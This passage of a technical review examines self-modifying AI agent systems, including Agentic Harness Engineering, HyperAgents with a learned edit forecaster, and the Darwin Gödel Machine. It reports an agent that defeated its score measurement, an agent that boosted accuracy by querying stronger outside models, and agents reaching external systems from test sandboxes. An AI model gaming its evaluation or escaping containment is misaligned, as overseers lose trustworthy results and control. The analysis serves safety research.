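Lin and colleagues describe the regression forecasts as about twice as good as chance, but that is uncertain. Random lists of the same length would have contained two or three correct forecasts on average, and five or more about one time in ten. The data come from a single run of the system, so they don't establish that the agent could foresee regressions better than chance.

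### Why side effects are harder to foresee

The agent starts each edit from a report on what went wrong in a failed task, so it already knows at least one task the edit should help. It has no such starting point for regressions. To predict which tasks the edit will break, it would have to work out why each passing task succeeds and whether the edit interferes with that.

Only a task that fails at least some of the time can be fixed, and about a quarter of attempts fail in any round. A random pick from the failing tasks would therefore be right roughly 20% to 25% of the time, not 6.5%. By this fairer standard, the agent's 33.7% precision in predicting fixes is about one and a half times as good as chance, rather than five times. Only passing tasks can regress, but most tasks pass, so the same correction raises the chance figure for regressions only from 5.6% to about 8%. The agent's 11.8%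 precision in predicting regressions is also about one and a half times as good as chance.

The agent may not be much better at reasoning about benefits than about harm, because much of its advantage on fixes comes from having a short list of failing tasks to choose from. A safety gate that relied on its regression forecasts would still have missed eight out of every nine regressions.

Many side effects also come from something that all tasks share, such as the time limit. An instruction to check the result once more can help the agent pass a task it would have failed through carelessness. But it also adds steps to every other task, and one that used to finish after 55 minutes may now run out of time. The agent can't identify that task from the instruction alone. It would also need to know how long each task takes and how many extra checks the model will make.

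Other regressions have nothing to do with the edit. Suppose a task passes half the time, whatever the harness does. With two attempts per round, it has a 31% chance of passing fewer times in the next round, even if nobody changes anything. Sixteen such tasks would produce five apparent regressions per round on average. No forecaster could predict these, so perfect recall is impossible.

Chance affects the fixes in the same way. The editing agent's instructions tell it to pay particular attention to tasks that pass only one of two attempts. Some of those will pass both next time even if the edit has no effect, and the system may credit the edit and keep it. The system also tests all of a round's edits together, so it can't separate their effects. Both edits in the fifth round listed the same four tasks, so the results couldn't show whether the instructions or the guard was responsible for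 any fixes.

### Edits that get in each other's way

An edit's effect also depends on the other edits already in place. Lin and colleagues took four parts of the final harness and added each one separately to the original harness:

| Harness | Success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the new long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
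| With the new middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interfere with each other. The memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing. After the first useful check, the others use up time and mostly find the same mistakes.

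The sum of 11.1 leaves out the system prompt, though, which lowered the score by 2.3 points when added alone. Including it brings the total to 8.8, which is 1.5 points more than the full harness gained. That difference is little more than one task in 89, too small to show interference by itself.

A clearer hint comes from the 30 hardest tasks, where the memory alone solved 63.3% and the full harness solved 53.3%, a loss of three tasks. These are also the longest tasks, where repeated checks should do the most damage. The sample is small, but the proposed mechanism is plausible and makes forecasting harder. An agent could correctly predict the effect of adding the memory to the original harness but be wrong about adding it to a harness that already checks its work twice.

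### Plausible edits that don't help

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that, unlike GPT-5.4, had to write an edit without seeing the results of any earlier edit. Each model read records of an agent's failures and wrote a patch for the agent's harness. The researchers then ran the agent again with the patch installed. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and worked in three simulated settings: shopping on a website, doing household chores described in text, and querying a database.

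Six large models with no special training for this job raised the agent's average success rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. These averages include many harmful patches. Of the 39 working patches that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for the household chores, 12 raised the success rate, 21 lowered it and 6 made no difference.

In the worst case, a patch took the agent from solving seven of ten tasks to solving none. Some tasks involved two objects, and the agent had been collecting both before putting either down. The patch estimated which stage of the task the agent had reached and forced it to put down the first object too early. The diagnosis sounded reasonable, but the patch overrode correct decisions. Shao and colleagues write that such models "optimize for plausibility" because they never find out whether an edit raises the success rate.

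The models also received only records of failures. This may explain part of the damage, because such records contain little about the behaviour that a patch must preserve.

Shao and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write better patches. They first trained it to imitate GPT-5.5 patches that had not lowered the agent's score, which raised the agent's success rate from 44.3% to 46.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 53.6%. In this stage, the model wrote eight patches for the failures in each batch of tasks. The reward for each patch was the change in the agent's average score over the whole batch, so a patch received a lower reward if it broke tasks the agent had already solved.

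The training also helped on new tasks. Given ten failures from each setting, the trained model wrote patches that raised success on 1,270 other tasks by 8.9 points. Patches by the much larger Qwen3.5-397B lowered success by 4.3 points.

These experiments didn't test whether the trained model could predict which tasks a patch would break. They do suggest that feedback from real runs matters more than model size. One of the trained model's best patches fixed six household tasks but broke one that had worked.

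*Self-Harness* takes a more cautious approach. Its agent also writes down the expected effect and risks of each edit, but the system decides whether to keep the edit based on test results, not these notes. It tests every edit on two sets of tasks, one of which the agent never sees, and accepts it only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. Because the rule compares totals, an edit that fixes six tasks in a set and breaks five can still be accepted.

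### Whether the final harness is better

It is also unclear whether the rise from 69.7% to 77.0% reflects a better harness. The editing agent studied failures on the same 89 tasks that produced the final score, and it had many attempts at them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Agentic Harness Engineering with a much simpler method that uses the same number of attempts but leaves the harness unchanged and tries each task five times.

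They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the tasks, and three models. For GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 79.2% | 87.1% |
| Edited harness, one attempt | 69.7% | 78.6% |

Editing the harness made the model perform worse when it had no test results and had to judge its own attempts. When it had test results, editing helped slightly, but repeated attempts helped far more.

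The last comparison somewhat favors repeated attempts over the edited harness. The tests identified a correct answer whenever one of the five attempts produced it, but in practice an agent seldom has the tests for its task. Repeated attempts also take five times as much compute on every new task, whereas improving the harness takes extra compute only once.

The more serious result is that the average success rate over the three models was unchanged, at 63.2%, on tasks the editing agent hadn't seen. Wang and colleagues let the agent work on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best harness, and tested that harness on the remaining 34. With so few test tasks, they could have missed a real gain of a few points. They also ran fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and switched off a helper that searches the web for ideas from other coding agents, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the original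 experiment.

Lin and colleagues' own tests on other models and tasks fit the same pattern. On the original 89 tasks, their final harness also raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, while using 12% fewer tokens. The edits seem to carry over much better to new models than to new tasks.

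This also limits what the forecasts can show. The agent's correct forecasts were about tasks whose failures it had just read. Once the harness is in use, people will send tasks that aren't on any list, and nobody has measured how well an agent can predict which of those an edit will help or harm.

Wang and colleagues did find that editing the harness clearly helped in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools for each game. The agent got constant feedback from the game. The researchers also counted the best score from each run, so a harmful edit could waste moves but couldn't lower a score the agent had already reached.

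## The Improvement Dynamics Model: a forecaster that learns from past edits

In Agentic Harness Engineering, the editing agent attaches its forecasts to a finished edit and fails to predict most regressions. Xie and colleagues' system gets a forecast while the edit is still a draft and uses it to decide whether the agent should rework the draft before testing it. A separate program, the Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM), makes the forecasts, and the system also rewrites this program as it learns where the forecasts went wrong.

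### HyperAgents, the system underneath

Xie and colleagues added the IDM to HyperAgents, an existing self-modifying system. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the system is tested on, such as changing a piece of software. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a tool for running commands, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

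In each generation, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent's meta agent writes an edit, and the system tests the edited copy, called the child. The meta agent can't change the language model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of generations. In the main experiments it also can't change the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

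One test was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71%, but this overstates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format and would have scored zero whatever it predicted.

Meta agents also became better at editing. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them improve a fresh task agent for grading mathematical solutions. The evolved meta agents raised its accuracy by 62 percentage points within 50 attempts, while the original meta agent achieved no gain.

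Several of the evolved meta agents had written code to record their own edits. In one run, the meta agent noted that an edit had made the paper reviewer far too lenient. The reviewer accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy was 52%, down from 61% two generations earlier. The meta agent learned this only by testing the edit. The IDM uses records like these to forecast such results before the test.

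### From a draft to a tested child

The IDM sends a language model the parent's code, the parent's result on each task, the proposed edit and the history of earlier edits. The model estimates the probability of each possible outcome on each task. In coding, the possible outcomes are a patch that passes the tests and the three kinds of failure described earlier. The failures all score zero, but they need different repairs.

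The average probability of success over the tasks is the draft's predicted score, *ŷ*. The meta agent has to reconsider the draft if

$$\hat{y}(\text{draft}) - b < y(\text{parent})$$

Here *y* is the parent's measured score, and *b* is the average amount by which the current IDM has overestimated past scores. Suppose the IDM predicts that a draft will solve 45% of the ten tasks used for this comparison, and its predictions have been 10 points too high on average. The corrected prediction is 35%, so if the parent solved four of the ten (40%), the draft goes back for revision.

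The meta agent then receives the forecast in the same session, along with an instruction to check for likely failures. It can revise only once. The IDM makes another forecast, for the final version, and the system tests the child even if that forecast is poor.

A mistaken forecast therefore can't approve a bad edit or block a good one. But a false alarm can lead the meta agent to spoil a good draft while trying to repair it, and the original draft then never runs.

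When the meta agent changes a draft, nobody learns whether the forecast behind the change was right. The published accuracy figures cover only forecasts of versions that ran. In a typical coding run, the rule sent back 27 of 40 drafts, and it is unknown how many of them would have scored below their parents.

### How the forecaster earns its replacement

Every five generations, the meta agent starts a separate session to rewrite the IDM's code and instructions. It can read past edits, their forecasts and their results. The system discards changes to any other file during this session, and discards changes to the IDM during ordinary sessions. The meta agent therefore can't make a weak edit look better by adjusting the forecaster at the same time.

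The new IDM then has to forecast the next five edits, none of which existed when the meta agent wrote it. It receives only what was known before each test, and the old IDM stays in use during the trial. The new version takes over if it has a lower prediction loss and its centred mean squared error (CMSE) is no higher. For coding, the prediction loss is Brier loss. CMSE measures errors in the predicted score after removing any steady bias:

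$$\text{CMSE} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(e_j - \bar{e})^2$$

Here *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the predicted score minus the actual score for edit *j*, and *ē* is the average of the five errors. Two invented forecasters show why the bias is left out:

| Forecaster | Errors on five edits (points) | Average error | CMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10, +10, +10, +10, +10 | +10 | 0 |
| B | +20, −20, +10, −10, 0 | 0 | 200 |

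B's forecasts are right on average but unreliable for any one edit. A's forecasts are always 10 points too high, so subtracting 10 points makes them exact, and the revision rule already does this.

Five edits are a small sample, so a worse forecaster could pass by luck. They give at least 50 forecasts of individual tasks, but one edit can affect many tasks in the same way, so those forecasts tend to be right or wrong together.

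Unlike the forecaster that Plein and colleagues trained, an IDM does not need thousands of recorded runs. It can learn from the 40 or fewer edits in a run because the meta agent rewrites its instructions and code without changing the language model's weights.

### A syntax error and the Beer Song task

In one coding run, the meta agent edited the task agent's prompt and left some of the text outside its quotation marks. The mistake would have looked something like this:

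```python
prompt = """Read the tests before editing."""
Check the result before finishing.
```

Python can't parse the second line, so the program wouldn't start. For every task, the IDM gave an 88% probability that the run would not finish, which left at most 12% for success. The draft went back for revision. The meta agent fixed the quotation marks and checked the syntax, and the child then solved 11 tasks.

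The forecast was correct and useful, but the system may not have needed it. The meta agent had already noticed the damage but ran out of tool calls before finishing the repair. A second session with no forecast might have led to the same result. Python's syntax check would also have found the error in a fraction of a second, with certainty.

A forecast from a run on paper review was harder to replace with a simple check. The meta agent had written code to clean up one kind of stray character in papers' text. The IDM's explanation was that the edit wouldn't affect most papers. The meta agent then looked through saved papers, found leftover template text that the cleanup had missed, and extended the edit to remove it.

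The Beer Song task shows what the IDM learned from its records. The task is to write a Python program that produces the lyrics of a counting song about bottles of beer. HyperAgents gives this task and nine others to every new version, so it builds up a long record. During one run, the meta agent added code to the IDM to calculate how often each task had ended in each outcome, along with an instruction to use these rates as a starting point.

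Xie and colleagues compared the old and new IDMs on the same past edit, after which the Beer Song patch had failed its tests:

| Forecast | Old IDM | New IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes | 57% | 32% |
| Patch fails its tests | 34% | 58% |

The two largest terms of the Brier loss show the size of the improvement:

> Old: (0.57 − 0)² + (0.34 − 1)² ≈ 0.76
> New: (0.32 − 0)² + (0.58 − 1)² ≈ 0.28

The other two outcomes add at most 0.01 to the score. The old forecast therefore did slightly worse than assigning equal probability to all four outcomes, which would score 0.75.

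The new forecast is better, probably because it draws on how the task usually ends rather than on a better understanding of the edit. In a later generation, the IDM's stated approach was "staying close to historical rates". That is sensible for most edits but helps little with an edit that changes those rates. Past rates also go out of date. *DREvo* (2026), which describes another system that uses old edits to guide new ones, warns that historical evidence may become invalid as the harness changes.

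The instructions of an IDM that evolved on paper review and robotics give nearly the opposite advice. They describe the parent's result as "a baseline to update rather than a label to copy", and warn against relying on it when the same changed code affects many tasks at once. The syntax error is an example, since the parent's successes didn't help predict the results of a child that couldn't start.

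### How good the forecasts are

In five coding runs, Xie and colleagues made 28 comparisons between a new IDM and the one it was meant to replace. The new one had a lower Brier loss in 19. If the rewrites made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time, so the rewriting probably helps. But the other nine rewrites didn't improve the forecasts. The meta agent couldn't reliably tell whether its changes to the forecaster were improvements, so it was necessary to test them on later edits.

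In another test, successive IDMs forecast the same early edits, taken from the first five generations of selected runs. Across the four kinds of task, the last version's loss was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first version's. But the meta agent probably had the results of these edits available when it wrote the later versions. The 28 comparisons are better evidence because they tested new IDMs on edits that didn't exist when those IDMs were written.

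Xie and colleagues tested how much an edit's content improves the IDM's forecasts by withholding the edit in 15 cases and giving the model only the parent's code, the parent's results and the history. The combined loss for paper review and robotics was 16.25% lower when the IDM was given the edit, so its forecasts do use the edit's content, at least on these tasks. Robotics accounts for only about 2% of the combined loss, so the result is weak evidence about robotics alone. The test didn't include coding.

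Percentage reductions don't show how accurate the forecasts are. The most useful figures for judging accuracy come from the trial of the IDM that had learned to use past rates. Its Brier loss on the new edits was 0.595, only 3.5% lower than the old version's 0.617. Both beat the 0.75 for an even spread, but that is easy to do.

A harder one is a forecaster that ignores the edit and always gives the overall share of each outcome. Suppose 30% of attempts pass, 60% fail their tests and 5% end in each of the other two ways. Always forecasting those shares gives an average loss of

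$$1 - (0.30^2 + 0.60^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.545$$

These shares are invented, and a real forecaster wouldn't know them exactly in advance. But if the real mix was similar, the improved IDM did worse than a fixed set of four numbers.

### What the forecasts add to a second look

Runs with the IDM had better results. For each coding run, Xie and colleagues averaged the best score found so far over 40 generations, so finding good agents early raised the average. The median over five runs was 0.306 with the IDM and 0.210 for plain HyperAgents. They then tested the best agent from each run on 166 new tasks. The starting agent solved 16.27% of these (27 tasks). The typical gain was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with the IDM and 5.42 points (9 tasks) without it.

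Part of this advantage comes from using more tokens. A run with the IDM used an average of 170 million tokens, about three and a half times as many as plain HyperAgents. When both used the same number, the IDM's lead in search score fell from 46% to 10.9%. The comparison on new tasks used agents from complete runs, so it doesn't adjust for the difference in token use.

The meta agent also reconsidered its drafts, which could help even without a forecast. Xie and colleagues tested this with a version that reconsiders every draft but never sees a forecast. The table compares this version with the others. The three middle search scores are calculated from the published differences between medians.

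| Method | Search score | Average success of children | Children given the full test | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HyperAgents | 0.210 | 17.0% | 5.0% | 49 |
| Reconsider every draft, no forecast | 0.262 | 29.3% | 35.0% | 139 |
| Reconsider every draft, with forecast | 0.289 | 36.5% | 57.5% | 208 |
| Reconsider if forecast is low, IDM never updated | 0.279 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 135 |
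| Reconsider if forecast is low, IDM updated | 0.306 | 29.5% | 45.0% | 170 |

Reconsideration without forecasts accounts for more than half of the gain in search score, 0.052 out of 0.096. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full method leads reconsideration without forecasts by 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. With equal tokens, the lead is 1.2 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 4.8. Both intervals include zero, so the five runs per method are consistent with forecasts that help, have no effect or do some harm. The full method's lead over an IDM that is never updated is just as uncertain.

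The scoring also exaggerates small differences. A child gets the full test of 60 tasks only if it solves at least four of the first ten. Otherwise the system counts the other 50 as failures, so a child that solves three of ten scores 5%. One more success could raise that to 30% or more. Only two of 40 children reached the full test in a typical run of plain HyperAgents, and the search score depends heavily on how early the first child reaches it.

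The average success of all the children on the ten tasks that every child attempts avoids this problem. By this measure, the full method scores 29.5%, about the same as the 29.3% from reconsidering every draft without a forecast. The forecasts seem to help more when the meta agent sees one for every draft and reconsiders them all, which raises the average to 36.5%. This is the best sign that the content of the forecasts is useful. It also suggests that the revision rule accepts drafts that would have improved if reconsidered.

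Even this comparison doesn't show that the forecasts have to be accurate, because a vague warning might make the meta agent check its work just as carefully. A simple test would be to give the agent a forecast written for a different edit, but none of the five methods does this.

The gains on the other tasks were smaller. The IDM raised the median search score by 5.9% on paper review. In mathematical grading, agents developed with a new IDM scored 4 percentage points higher on unseen solutions than agents from plain HyperAgents. Starting with the IDM from paper review and robotics added another 4 points. All five runs that started this way used the same IDM, which the researchers had picked partly because it had few rules specific to its old tasks, so it isn't known how often an evolved forecaster would transfer this well.

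### Revising, choosing and approving

A weak forecast can be enough for choosing which edit to test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) has an agent write eight edits at a time and run only the one with the highest predicted score. The forecaster is a simple formula that uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers calculated from the text of the edit. The correlation between its ranking and the measured ranking was only 0.18 to 0.34.

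On a set of short Python problems, agents found this way with GPT-4o solved 87.0%, compared with 84.2% when the formula used only the parent's success rate. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 5.0 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 1.3 points and the interval included zero. Darzi and colleagues used at least two-thirds of their test runs to collect examples for fitting the formula.

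Approving an edit without running it would take much more accuracy. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when a change is safe to adopt. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit may shift its average score on the other 60% by up to 5 points. In the worst case, that shift lowers the overall score by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The gains on failed tasks must therefore add more than 3 points to the overall score, plus a margin for error in the estimates. The paper gets those estimates from test runs. An IDM could replace the runs only if it reliably predicted changes of a few points, and a Brier loss of about 0.6 gives no reason to think it can.

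The IDM's forecasts are good enough to prompt a second look at a draft, since the test that follows will catch most mistakes. They would become less reliable if the system used them to approve drafts, because the meta agent sees the forecast and could keep revising a draft until the forecast was high. Some of those revisions would raise the forecast without improving the draft. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same risk for any evaluation that a self-improving agent optimizes against. Xie and colleagues limit the risk by allowing only one revision before running the child.

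## The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing every rewritten version

HyperAgents tests every child it produces, whatever the forecast. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, doesn't forecast scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code and then runs each new version on coding tasks to measure how good it is.

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require proof that an edit will help. Zhang and colleagues think such proof is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the AI system. Even a tool for running tests, which seems sure to help a coding agent, may suit one project but confuse the agent on another. The result depends on the language model's training and on the task. The researchers compare their method to biological evolution, where nothing checks a mutation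 in advance.

### One iteration, step by step

The first agent has a tool for running commands and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeps the same weights throughout. A run has 80 iterations, and each produces one new agent.

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of one task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
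3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a longer test.
5. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive with its score. The system discards the rest.

The archive therefore keeps agents that scored worse than their parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

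$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here *a* is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of working children it already has.

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

An agent that solves half its tasks but has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as an agent that solves a fifth and has no children. This gives weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. In the line of descent to the best agent on SWE-bench, a child scored below its parent twice. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), goes further and guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

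One of the most useful edits let the agent replace a piece of text in a file if that text occurred there exactly once, and many later agents built on it. Other agents tried different code for the same kind of fine-grained editing, and their scores varied greatly. A forecaster who knew only that an edit would "let the agent change part of a file" couldn't have predicted which version would work well.

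### Gains, costs and failed versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among human-designed open-source agents whose results the benchmark's team had checked, the best scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and about $5 on Polyglot, where the agents used the cheaper model o3-mini for the tests.

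Much of the money went to versions that failed. Only 41 of the 80 new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. The other 39 had lost an ability they needed to solve tasks and to modify themselves again.

Many of the working versions were also worse than their parents. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the public records of these runs. Of 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Scores rose by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 44% of the working versions would have scored below their parents. On that rough estimate, about 23 of the 80 new agents equalled or beat their parents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and agents built on newer models may damage themselves less often.

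*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar setbacks in a different system, an agent that could change its own code while running. The agent made 100 attempts to improve at mathematics problems. Its performance fell at some point in 92 of them, and in 14 it finished worse than it started. Another 4 attempts ended unexpectedly, typically after the agent had changed the code it used to improve itself.

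### Removing the archive or the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are for 50 tasks:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | |
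| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

They conclude that the system needs both its archive and its ability to edit itself. But the last row exaggerates the value of the archive, because that version also lacks selection by score. Every working child replaces its parent, even if it scores worse. A version that always chooses the best agent still selects by score, and it scores about 10 points below the complete system instead of 27.

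The value of self-editing is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that better agents make better edits, so gains build on each other. Rong He found no sign in the records that edits by better parent agents raised scores more. But agents that edited themselves produced working children more often, as the table's last column also indicates.

To see how much selection alone could achieve, Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effects averaged zero, half of them helpful and half harmful. The simulated system tested the edits and chose parents by the real system's rules. Its typical best score was 51%, against 50% in the real run. The system could therefore have improved as much as it did without any ability to tell good edits from bad ones in advance. The simulation took its settings from the real runs, so it doesn't prove that the real edits were neutral on average.

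In nine out of ten simulated runs, the complete system's best score fell between 37% and 65%, compared with 31% to 59% when the first agent made every edit. A difference of 11 points between two single runs could therefore be chance. The Polyglot result is more reliable because three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although the version without self-editing ran only once.

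The agents' edits also weren't noticeably better at fixing the failures that prompted them than at fixing other failures. In about 12 of 145 cases across six runs, the edit fixed the task that o1 had read. A failed task chosen at random would have been fixed in about 16. The instructions asked for general improvements, but an edit that removes the cause of a failure should still fix that failure more often than others. The analysis would very probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points.

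The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came largely from testing many edits and building on the ones that worked, so they are only as trustworthy as the tests.

### What a test can establish

A test shows how an agent did on certain tasks in certain runs. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks all come from two Python projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, and the longer test adds only the astronomy library Astropy. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix code in Django, but weaker evidence that it can do other tasks.

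Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements generalize by moving their best agents to other models and tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 1.3 points higher than the first agent with one new model and 1.2 points higher with another. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements generalize, though the researchers cite them as support.

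A test can also miss rare behaviour on the tasks it covers. An agent that deletes a user's files once in 1,000 tasks has a 94% chance of completing 60 tasks without deleting any. Even if it did delete something, the score would record only whether the task passed.

Even for ordinary success rates, 60 tasks give a noisy estimate. If an edit changes the results of a share *q* of the tasks, and the gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the measured change on *N* tasks is roughly

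$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}$$

For a typical edit, 13 of 58 results change, so *q* is 0.22 and the standard error is about 6 points. An edit with a true benefit of 1 point would appear harmful more than 40% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 9,000 tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has 500. At the price of the original tests, running 9,000 tasks would cost over $50,000 for a single edit.

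### Why the best score is usually too high

Choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. Suppose 40 agents are equally good, and each has a 40% chance of solving any task. After 60 tasks each, the best score will typically be about 54%, which is 14 points too high even though each test was sound.

The Polyglot results suggest a bias of this kind. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose among agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. The first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for it. The real gain was therefore about 16 or 17 points, not 24. Part of the difference may come from edits that suit those particular tasks, a risk that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* attributes to repeated use of one fixed test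 set.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the bias in a simpler setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the system's accuracy on questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, at most 39% of the proposals were real improvements, so the system often accepted a harmful change because of a lucky score. These mistakes can accumulate over a long run.

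A partial remedy is to keep some tasks out of the selection process and use them only to compare the first agent with the current one. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. This corrects the reported gain but doesn't undo the harmful changes the system has already accepted.

### Higher scores without the intended improvement

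Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of chance on the score, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one version of the agent earned a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the fault it was meant to fix.

A system can also raise its score in a way that nobody has ruled out. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on their agent, its accuracy on mathematics problems was 90.6%, compared with 64.2% under the restrictions, mainly because it had started querying stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help. The answers were better, but the higher score is weak evidence that the agent had improved its own methods.

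The tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine had another possible weakness. When o1 diagnosed a failed task, it could read the hidden tests for that task, so it might have proposed an edit that contained the answer. o1 was instructed to propose improvements that would work on any project. The score could not have revealed such cheating, but the researchers inspected the edits and found none.

### Making the test run safe

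As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. They also let the agents change only their own Python code, not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers didn't use the resulting agents for real work.

The archive also records every change and the agent it came from, so a person can trace a fault to its source and go back to an earlier version. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, the team used this record to discover that an agent had defeated the measurement. But the system tests new versions without waiting for anyone's approval, so the record can help people find a harmful edit only after it has run.

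Testing each new version removes the need to predict an edit's score, but someone still has to judge beforehand that the test is safe to run. About half of the new versions on SWE-bench were broken in some way, and this became clear only when the system ran them.

The judgement requires a guarantee that no version can cause harm outside the sandbox, whatever its code does, rather than a forecast for each edit. Like the guarantees about seL4, this one depends on assumptions. The sandbox must have no flaw that an agent can exploit, and the connections it permits must be harmless. Some connection is hard to avoid, because agents like these call language models that run on other companies' computers.

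Zhang and colleagues consider their research safe because they take precautions such as sandboxing and because current models have limited abilities. The second reason is a prediction about what an agent will be able to do, and researchers have to make it again as the system improves, since a sandbox that holds one agent may not hold a more capable descendant. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reported test runs in which agents reached external systems, and Anthropic also reported such runs.

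A stricter sandbox makes such a run less likely but also makes the test less informative. If the sandbox blocks network access, the researchers can't observe how the agent would behave with it. To find out, they must eventually allow a connection and decide that this is safe before they have seen the agent use one.

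## How small errors add up over many self-modifications

An agent that keeps modifying itself has to approve one change after another, so even a small error rate adds up. If each approved change has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 100 changes is harmful is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

| Chance of harm per change | 10 changes | 100 changes | 1,000 changes |
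|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each of 100 self-modifications has a 1% chance of being harmful and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 63%. The mistakes may not be independent, because one blind spot in a safety gate can let many similar changes through. Harmful changes would then cluster in some runs, so the chance that a run has at least one would be below 63%. The average number per run would still be 100 × 1% = 1.

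A harmful change matters less if it can be found and undone. Agentic Harness Engineering, for example, reverts edits that fail the next round of tests. The 63% figure is most worrying when the harm is irreversible or the tests don't detect it.

### An agent that always chooses perfectly

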